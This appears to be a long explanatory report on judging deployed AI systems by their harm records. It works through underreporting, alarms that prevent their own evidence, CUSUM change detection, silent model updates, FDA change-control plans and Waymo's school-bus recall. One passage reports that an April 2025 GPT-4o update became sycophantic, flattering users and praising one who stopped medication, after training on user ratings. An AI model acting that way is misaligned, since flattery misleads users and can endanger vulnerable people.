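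Wrongly attributed harms make good and poor designs harder to tell apart. Suppose that in the invented example (1 harm per 10,000 uses for a good design, 3 for a poor one), every system's record also includes an average of one unrelated harm per 10,000 uses. A good design then averages two reports and a poor one four. Three reports in 10,000 uses are only 1.08 times as probable under the poor design as under the good one, down from 3.7 times without the unrelated harms, so they provide almost no evidence of which design a system has.

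### If companies report one harm in five

No one knows how many harms go unreported. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the research literature has no single estimate of the rate of AI-related harm in medicine relative to use. If companies in the invented example report one harm in five, a good design averages 0.2 reports per 10,000 uses and a poor one 0.6.

| Who reports | Replace after 10,000 uses at | Good systems removed | Poor systems kept |
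|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports every harm | 2 reports | 26% | 20% |
| Everyone reports one in five | 2 reports | 2% | 88% |
| Everyone reports one in five | 1 report | 18% | 55% |
| Good designs: every harm. Poor designs: one in five | 2 reports | 26% | 88% |

A reviewer who doesn't know that reports are missing keeps the cutoff at two and retains nearly nine in ten poor systems. Lowering the cutoff to one is the best rule available to a reviewer who does know, but it still retains more than half of the poor systems. A record with no reports raises the chance that the design is good from 70% to only 78%, whereas it would raise it to 95% if companies reported everything.

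More uses can make up for unreported harms, because the accuracy of the review depends only on the expected number of reports. The reviewer needs five times as many uses for the same accuracy. Holding both errors to 5% with a single check takes about 260,000 uses instead of 52,000, and a poor system would harm an average of 78 people in that time instead of 16.

If careful developers report a larger share of harms than careless ones, even a long record of use may not show which system is safer. In the invented example, if the good system's careful developer reports 60% of harms and the poor system's careless developer reports 20%, both systems average 0.6 reports per 10,000 uses, and their records cannot be told apart however long they are used. If the careful developer instead reports every harm, the good system averages ten reports after 100,000 uses and the poor one six, so a reviewer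 who compares the counts will prefer the poor system about four times in five.

The threat of replacement makes this worse. With a cutoff of two reports, an honest but careless developer loses the contract 80% of the time. It could cut that risk to 26% by taking care while still reporting every harm, or to 12% by staying careless and hiding four harms in five, which would probably cost less.

The reviewer therefore needs a source of harms that the developer doesn't control, even if it covers only part of the system's use. Suppose auditors read a random sample of patients' files and find 50 harms, of which the company had reported 10. The company's reporting rate is then about one in five, so 40 reports across the whole service imply about 200 harms. This assumes that the auditors and the company miss harms independently of each other. But both tend to catch the most obvious harms, so the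 true reporting rate is probably lower than the estimate.

### The alarm that prevents its own evidence

Even perfect reporting would not solve the problem researchers call performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if an alarm warns doctors early of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of the body's reaction to an infection, they can give antibiotics, and the shock may never happen.

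Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, of whom 49 would go into shock without extra treatment. One alarm flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 49, and prompt treatment prevents shock in 30 of those 40. A second alarm also flags 100 patients but finds only 20 of the 49, and doctors have learned to ignore it.

| | Good alarm, doctors act on it | Worse alarm, doctors ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would go into shock untreated | 40 | 20 |
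| Flagged patients who do go into shock | 10 | 20 |
| Alarms that seem correct | 10% | 20% |
| Shock among all 1,000 patients | 19 | 49 |

A reviewer who checks whether the alarms came true would keep the worse system. Counting cases of shock among all the patients gives the right answer, but only if the reviewer knows that there would have been 49 cases without the alarm. Nobody observes that number once every ward uses the alarm.

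The bias can also run the other way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes models that harm a group of patients but still predict accurately, because the harm makes the predictions come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a group of patients won't benefit from a treatment, doctors may withhold it, and the patients then do badly, as predicted. The paper also proves that a model whose risk estimates match the observed rates before and after deployment has changed nothing, and so is useless for decisions. A reviewer who sees perfect accuracy after release should ask whether anyone is acting on the predictions.

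*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reviews a study of TREWS, a sepsis alarm, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for other differences. But the quick responses were not assigned at random, and hospitals or shifts that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

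The same review reports that a widely used commercial sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Both figures are poor, but only 10% of alerts from the good alarm in the example would appear correct, so a reviewer has to know how often doctors acted on the alerts before blaming the model.

### What to monitor instead

What the reviewer wants to compare with the alarm's prediction is the patient's outcome under ordinary care. Hospitals observe this only for the patients whom doctors did not treat. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask when those patients are enough. A simple average over them misleads, because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated and may change their habits as they come to trust the alarm. Feng and colleagues instead compare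 untreated patients who had the *same* predicted risk, for example all those whom the model put at 40%. This works under either of two assumptions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors don't choose whom to treat using anything else that bears on the outcome, unless the hospital has recorded it and the analysis accounts for it. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
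- Doctors do use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, but it distorts the comparison by the same amount throughout. The reviewer then can't tell how accurate the alarm is, but can tell whether it has got worse.

The second assumption requires only that the gap between untreated patients and the whole group at the same predicted risk stays constant. Suppose the untreated patients' rate of shock is always ten percentage points below the group's true rate. If their rate rises from 30% to 45%, the true rate has risen from 40% to 55%, and a model that was accurate before now underestimates the risk by 15 points. The assumption fails if doctors start to trust the alarm more and leave only the healthiest flagged patients untreated. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the reviewer has no untreated patients left to compare.

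A second paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), sets out three quantities a hospital could monitor. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, which doctors use to decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. All three quantities concern what would happen to patients under a given choice, whether or not the doctor made it.

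| What the hospital tracks | Assumptions if doctors choose who gets a follow-up | Assumptions if chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of predictions that would prove right | Conditional exchangeability, and every kind of patient sometimes gets each option | Every patient has some chance of each option |
| The same share within chosen groups of patients | As above | As above |
| Whether predicted risks are more extreme than true risks, by more than a set margin, in any group | Conditional exchangeability | None |

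The first is the easiest to explain to a hospital board. But it relies on patients who got the less usual option, and there are fewer of them as the model improves and doctors follow it more closely. The first two require a study period, after launch but before monitoring starts, in which analysts learn how doctors decide. The third avoids both problems, but it is harder to interpret and may raise an alarm over errors in a very small group.

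Feng and colleagues compared the methods in twelve simulated settings in which the model suddenly became less accurate. A naive method that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the third consistently detected the decline best. Randomising the follow-ups helped only if the decline affected patients who received them, so Feng and colleagues consider the third method without randomisation a reasonable choice for this model.

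That is good evidence about how to notice a model getting worse, at least where hospitals record what doctors base their decisions on. Data from ordinary practice cannot confirm that hospitals do record this. Another limitation is that the three quantities measure the model's accuracy, while a reviewer deciding whether to keep or remove a system wants to know whether patients do better with it. Feng and colleagues point out that answering this question requires a different kind of randomisation.

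Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose the most direct test of performativity, the effect of predictions on the outcomes they predict. They assign predictions to people at random and check whether the outcomes differ. By their formula, detecting a fall in the rate of shock from 40% to 10% takes 16 patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38% takes about 4,600 per group, and detecting a difference between 3 and 1 harms per 10,000 takes about 38,000. Those sizes give only about an even chance of detection, and an 80% chance requires twice as many patients. A hospital also could not ethically withhold a working sepsis alarm for half of the patients it flags.

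A less drastic option uses the alarm's threshold. If doctors treat patients who score above it and not those below, patients just above and just below are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes is mostly due to the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes this comparison as nearly as reliable as a randomised trial, but the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

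A hospital may be able to check its imaging software against radiologists' written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from these reports and compares them with the software's predictions, and staff examine the disagreements. This is quick, but a radiologist who saw the software's answer first may have repeated its mistake, and the comparison would then miss it.

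A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

### Counting AI incidents of every kind

Outside medicine and transport, reviewers mostly have collections of news stories. The AI Incident Database, the source of the most quoted totals, counts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Its editors group reports of the same event into one entry and do not check every claim themselves. According to the database's history, they had no compulsory reports to draw on, so they collected incidents covered in the popular or research press.

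The database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 (Williams and Scurrell, *The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026), 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Williams and Scurrell consider all these totals severe underestimates. Totals for earlier years also keep changing as editors add old incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

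The total grew 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. If AI use grew by more than that and the press reported the same share of incidents, incidents per use fell. That share probably changed too. It may have grown with public interest in AI, or shrunk for familiar failures such as invented legal citations, which stop being news after the first few dozen cases.

The number of incidents recorded also depends on the method used to collect them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, although the OECD's monitor also relies on news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

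These databases are still useful for learning which kinds of failure occur. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects their statistics, and compares incidents that drew a response from developers or authorities with similar ones that did not. But dividing a database's incident count for a company by the company's number of users gives a figure that depends mostly on how closely journalists watch it.

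Compulsory reporting will fill some of the gaps. Williams and Scurrell blame the undercount partly on companies' commercial interests and partly on the high reporting thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The European law requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, once they have established a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, which a provider that never investigates may never do.

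California's law applies to developers of the most powerful models and covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York has passed a similar law. These state laws may reveal rare and alarming failures that companies would rather keep quiet, but they would not cover a wrongly renewed prescription. All three laws require reports of incidents but not of how much a system is used, so a reviewer would still need those figures from the company.

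### Who gets a system withdrawn

Public bodies sometimes abandon an algorithm for reasons other than its harm rate. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare records with yearly tax data, assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, and demanded repayment from those who seemed to have received too much. Recipients and their advocates objected for about three years. The government stopped relying on the averaging alone in November 2019, the same month it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

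England's exam regulator moved much faster in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled school-leaving exams, and the regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered about 39% of them. Students protested, and within a week the government went back to the teachers' grades.

In both cases the people affected knew the decision and had their own evidence of the right answer, in payslips or teachers' predictions. They could also work out roughly what the rule was and object to it directly, so nobody had to establish how often it went wrong compared with an alternative. Famous cases like these make protest look more powerful than it is, because an agency that quietly drops a tool after its own tests rarely makes the news. A patient whose scan the software misread has much less evidence of the error than a student with a lowered grade. Hospitals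 could start by telling patients when software was used in a diagnosis, since patients who don't know can't report that it was involved.

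## Systems that are updated while under review

After deploying an AI system, developers usually retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or repair faults, and any of these changes can raise or lower the harm rate. Most of the calculations so far treated the system as fixed, which is suitable for a single version (the system between two updates). But a reviewer who has watched four versions still has to decide how much weight to give their harm records when judging the fifth.

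An update can introduce a fault that a system's earlier record could not have revealed, as happened with Waymo's cars. By July 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles, according to NHTSA. In August the company issued a routine release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions, combined with an existing feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and said that it first appeared with that release.

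### How much of the old record counts

Suppose every version starts with an empty record. If the developer updates the invented system every 10,000 uses, the reviewer never has more than 10,000 uses to judge by, which is too few to tell good systems from poor ones reliably. The developer can also avoid reaching a cutoff of two harms by releasing a small update after each version's first harm.

Carrying the whole record over is no better, because the earlier uses can delay detection of a rise in harm. Say a good system has caused 10 harms in 100,000 uses when an update triples its harm rate, and 6 harms follow in the next 20,000 uses. Those 6 harms are 13 times as probable under a poor design as under a good one, but the full record of 16 harms in 120,000 uses is still about 600 times as probable under a good design. The full record would not become more probable under the poor design until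 about 70,000 uses after the update, by which time the updated system would have harmed about 21 people. If the system had been used a million times before the update, the delay would be ten times as long.

A reviewer who can estimate how often updates go wrong can use Bayes' rule to give the old version's record partial weight. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of making a good system permanently poor. A system that was certainly good before an update is then 95% likely to be good after it, and a longer record from before the update cannot raise that figure. Three harms in the new version's first 10,000 uses would lower it to 84%, while a system picked at random from the pool would be at 39% after the same record. Six harms in 20,000 uses would lower the updated system's figure to 59%.

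Without new evidence, confidence that the system is still good falls with each update. After seven updates the chance is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. This is the same as for a system drawn at random from the invented pool, so the old record is no longer a reason to prefer this one. After ten updates the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Reviewers seldom know the 5%, but they can use a cruder method and shrink the old counts at each update. If they keep a tenth of the old record in the example, it becomes 1 harm in 10,000 uses. Adding the 6 new harms gives 7 in 30,000, which is 5.4 times as probable under a poor design. Reviewers can then detect bad updates much sooner, but after a harmless update they discard nine-tenths of the old evidence even though it is still valid. With an update every 10,000 uses, the shrunken record would never exceed about 11,000 uses, barely more than the 10,000 they would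 have if they started over each time. Keeping half at each update would cap it at 20,000.

### Detecting a change

Statisticians have a method for the case where a process starts out fine and may go wrong at an unknown moment. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection, and it is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the invented example it works like this:

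1. The reviewer starts a running total at zero.
2. After each block of 10,000 uses, they score the block as 1.1 × harms − 2. This is the natural logarithm of the block's likelihood ratio, so a positive score is evidence of a poor design.
3. They add the score to the total. If the total is below zero, they put it back to zero.
4. They raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Apart from the resetting in step 3, this is the logarithm of the sequential test's running ratio. The resetting prevents an earlier version's good record from offsetting the harms of a later, worse version. It also means that the reviewer needn't know when the change happened, because the total always equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting points, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) explains.

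The threshold depends on how many false alarms the reviewer will put up with. With a threshold of *h*, a good system runs for at least *eʰ* blocks on average before a false alarm (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015)). To allow one per hundred blocks, or one per million uses, the reviewer sets *h* at the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6. In the following run, an update after block 4 makes the system poor:

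| Block | Harms | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | +2.4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 3 | +1.3 | 5.2: alarm |

The alarm comes 40,000 uses after the update. The total was last at zero after block 4, which correctly identifies the update responsible. The sequential test, run over all eight blocks, would have reached a ratio of only 4.8, below the required 20.

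For the average delay, divide the threshold by the average score of a poor block:

average score = 3 × ln 3 − 2 ≈ 1.3

delay ≈ 4.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.5 blocks, or roughly 35,000 uses

harms in that time ≈ 3.5 × 3 ≈ 11

This is a first-order approximation. The real delay is probably a little longer, because the reviewer looks only at the end of each block and the total usually overshoots the threshold. A more sophisticated rule wouldn't help much. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay. Allowing one false alarm per thousand blocks instead of one per hundred adds only about 18,000 uses to the delay.

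Detection is slow when the change is small. The next table uses the same formula and false-alarm rate, with the scoring rule adjusted for each size of change.

| Harms per 10,000 uses after the update (1 before) | Uses before the alarm | Harms before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35,000 | 11 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 430,000 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 9.5 million | 1,050 |

A reviewer can shorten these delays by monitoring a signal that supplies evidence faster than harm counts do. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to detecting when a language model's text stops being reliable. Each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, so with the same threshold of 4.6 the best possible delay is 1.3 tokens. Harm counts in the invented example supply 1.3 units per 10,000 uses. Physicians' corrections in the Utah pilot would supply evidence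 at a rate between these two, provided the physicians keep checking as carefully as before.

The reviewer also needs to know the harm rate before the change, and usually has to estimate it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, whose method for monitoring sepsis alarms was described in the previous section, assume that the system performed acceptably during an initial period and let the alarm threshold adjust as data accumulate. They suggest that a medical model could keep learning from new patients under such a monitor as long as its predicted risks stay accurate. If performance was already poor in the initial period, the monitor will use that poor performance as its baseline.

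### Changes that nobody announces

A hospital that uses a model through its vendor's interface may never learn that the model has been updated. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users who asked for "GPT-4" without naming a version moved from the older one to the newer one automatically. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the newer version put formatting marks around its code, which would still have broken a program that expected bare code.

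The vendor may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sampled answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different answers from the models Meta had published. The contracts against silent substitution described earlier are aimed at vendors who do this to save money, but it can also happen by accident. In August and September 2025 three infrastructure faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company later said its own evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting.

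Buyers can partly protect themselves. Many vendors sell dated versions, which a hospital can keep using until the vendor retires them. The hospital can also run a fixed set of inputs every week and compare the answers. This takes little effort and can reveal a change before anyone is hurt. The comparison can't show whether a change is harmful, and most changes will be harmless or good. Still, a hospital that finds a difference should treat it as an update, place less confidence in the old record and restart close monitoring.

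### Staged release and rollback

Developers often send a new version to a small share of users first. This helps more when reports of harm take longer to arrive. Suppose the invented system has a million uses a day and reports take a week. If an update makes the system poor and reaches everyone at once, it will cause 2,100 harms in that week, 1,400 more than the old version would have. If only 1% of uses go to the new version, it will cause 21 harms, 14 more than the old version would have caused in those uses.

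A staged release is slow for a small service. With 100,000 uses a month and 5% of them on the new version, collecting the 35,000 uses that the detector needs would take seven months. A staged release also delays repairs. Waymo released its fix for the school-bus fault in steps between 5 and 17 November 2025, and the last citation that the company linked to the fault is dated 14 November.

Running the old version alongside the new one and assigning each case to one of them at random gives the reviewer a fair comparison, because a flu season or a change in record-keeping affects both versions equally. But this method requires more exposure. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 against a poor update takes about 57,000 uses of each version if the old version's harm rate is unknown, compared with 23,000 uses of the new version alone if the reviewer already knows that rate.

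Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is the easiest remedy because staff need no retraining and the old version has a track record. It therefore requires much less evidence than replacing the vendor. If a new version has a 5% chance of being bad, it is expected to cause 0.1 more harms per 10,000 uses than the old one, so the developer should release it only if its benefits outweigh that. After three harms in the first 10,000 uses, the expected excess rises to about 0.3 per 10,000, and the reviewer can weigh the benefits against that figure without being sure that the update was bad. But a rollback also undoes the release's good changes. It is impossible if the vendor has deleted the old version, and dangerous if the old version had a security flaw.

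In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

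In May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what its checks had missed. The new version did well in standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. One of the changes had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with.

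OpenAI had tested the update in a staged release, but the trial favoured the bad version because it measured whether users liked the answers. The fault was discovered within days only because users could see it in their own conversations and post it. A version that gave slightly worse advice to one suicidal user in 10,000 would have passed the same checks without prompting the public posts that exposed this one. OpenAI also had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle. It promised afterwards to announce such changes and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measured results were good.

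### Limits set in advance

Medical regulators have tried to agree on permitted changes in advance. A US company that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, it can instead include a plan for future changes in its original application, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), an AI maker's plan should list the intended changes, describe how each will be developed, tested and released, and assess the risks.

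Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (how often it correctly identifies patients with the disease and patients without it). The company tested it on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. The company also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

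Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The share seems to be rising, since the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 30 among 295 clearances in 2025, or about 10%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 72% of the plans have all the elements the FDA recommends publicly reported. Among the plans that specify how users will be told of a change, 70% rely on revised labels or instructions and 30% on writing to customers directly.

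The more serious gap for outcome review is in monitoring. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans and found that none described continuous monitoring of performance or a preset level of decline that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both. If they don't, the maker has permission to change the device but no agreed point at which it must. The FDA's database of adverse events would not fill the gap either, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*.

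A plan covers only the changes the maker foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not allow a maker to let the system keep learning by itself, put it to a new use or swap in whatever model comes next. Makers who build on a general-purpose language model will want to swap in a new model every few months. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance but doesn't specify how much detail the definition needs (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). For now, European makers often sell a model that never changes, because an update can mean a new assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The record of a frozen model still describes the system in use, but the model's accuracy can decline as patients and hospital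 practice change.

Some developers now use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers and choose which version to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standards for such judges, and proposes that makers document a separate clinical evaluation of any update a judge has picked. The GPT-4o episode supports requiring a separate evaluation, because users' ratings served as the judge and the model had been trained on those ratings, which improved them.

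### Small changes that add up

A system can go from good to poor even if every update passes its test. Suppose the reviewer accepts a new version if its harm rate is no more than 10% above that of the previous version. After 12 updates that each raise the rate by 10%, the rate is 1.1¹², or about 3.1 times the original, and the hypothetical good design is slightly worse than the poor one. The reviewer would not detect any of these increases from harm counts, since detecting a 10% rise takes about 9.5 million uses.

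The remedy is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. US law does something similar. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a device that changes under a plan must stay substantially equivalent to the older product its clearance was based on, and only the original version of a device, before any planned changes, can serve as the comparison for later products. Fibresolve's fixed targets work the same way. However, a system that started well above a fixed minimum can still decline to that minimum before anyone has grounds to object.

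A CUSUM that keeps the original harm rate as its baseline will also detect the drift, but late. The detector set for rates of 1 and 3 starts to accumulate evidence only when the rate passes about 1.8, at the seventh update. A reviewer who restarts the baseline with each version will never detect the drift.

Repeated testing also raises the risk of approving a poor version. If a test wrongly passes 5% of poor versions, a developer who submits 20 poor candidates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The reviewer can cap the total error over the system's whole life at 5%, for example by allowing a 2.5% error on the first update, half that on the next, and so on. Each later update then needs stronger evidence than the one before, which eventually blocks good updates too. Theory for systems that change as they work is still new. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI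 analysts* (2026) covers an AI analyst that judges a series of scientific studies while its own procedure keeps changing, and lets it hand a study to a human expert instead of deciding.

### Did Waymo's school-bus fix work?

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case of the school-bus fault on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rising rate of such events, and on 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. All affected cars had the fix by 17 November, so the recall of 3,067 cars in December was a formality. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

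School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, so the school district could count incidents without relying on Waymo. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 23 January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). That is three more in five or six school weeks, compared with 20 in the first 14 or so. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would have had about a one-in-twenty chance, so the fix probably helped, although incidents continued.

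On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency says most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

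"Most" is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure before and after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and were spread over the roughly 35 school weeks in that period, the weekly rate fell by around 60%. The rate per mile fell further, because Waymo now drives about twice as far each week. But if those incidents all happened by mid-March, as the lack of later citations might suggest, they took place within about 14 school weeks and the weekly rate hardly changed. NHTSA could settle whether the rate fell by publishing the incident dates and, better still, the number of stopped school buses the cars met.

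Even if cars passed stopped school buses at the same rate after a software repair, that would not prove the repair had failed, because cars can pass buses for different reasons. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Software that responds correctly to a stopped bus can't prevent a remote assistant's mistake. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so human drivers may also be a poor benchmark.

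A child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the software or the assistant was at fault, so NHTSA has to answer two questions with different evidence. It can judge whether the repair worked by checking whether the original fault ever recurred, which should appear in Waymo's logs. Judging whether the service is now safe around school buses requires the number of incidents per encounter, whatever caused them. In November 2025 the Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were boarding and leaving buses until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and the district says Waymo refused. A pause of a few hours on school days would have been a small burden on Waymo, and the district would not have had to find out from camera footage whether the fix had worked.

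### Judging a system or its maker

Updating gives the reviewer an option besides keeping a flawed system or losing a useful one. Waymo repaired its whole fleet within 56 days of the first known event, and no authority could retrain every human driver in a city that fast. Two versions running side by side are also easier to compare cleanly than a system and its human alternative. Updates may also improve a system. If each of the hypothetical updates also had a 20% chance of making a poor system good, a system that started out good would have an 81% chance of being good after ten updates, instead of 60%.

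These advantages depend on the developer providing the old version, the logs and a note of what changed. Otherwise, the reviewer has a series of short records and no way to combine them. Even with all this material, the harm record measures the current system less and the developer more with each new version. The 5% in the example reflects the developer's testing, and a reviewer who wants to know whether next month's version will be safe mainly needs to know that figure.

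The FDA tried reviewing software developers directly in a pre-certification pilot that grew out of a 2017 plan. The pilot offered faster review to developers who could demonstrate organisational excellence, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach would need a new law.

Judging a developer by its past updates takes even longer than judging a system by its results. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a developer's updates go bad, a reviewer needs 59 updates in a row without a bad one, which takes nearly five years if updates are monthly. Each update also needs enough use to reveal a bad result. The developer's staff, owners and methods will have changed over that time so, as with the oldest versions of a system, it is unclear whether the oldest updates still count as evidence.

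A reviewer can learn more quickly by testing the developer's release process. Software engineers sometimes measure their testing by planting known faults and counting how many the tests find. A regulator could have a developer run its release checks on 20 deliberately damaged versions, mixed with sound ones. If the checks stopped all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of such faults, and no users would have been exposed to the damaged versions. The planted faults would have to include some that users enjoy, because otherwise a release process like OpenAI's in April 2025 could catch every one.
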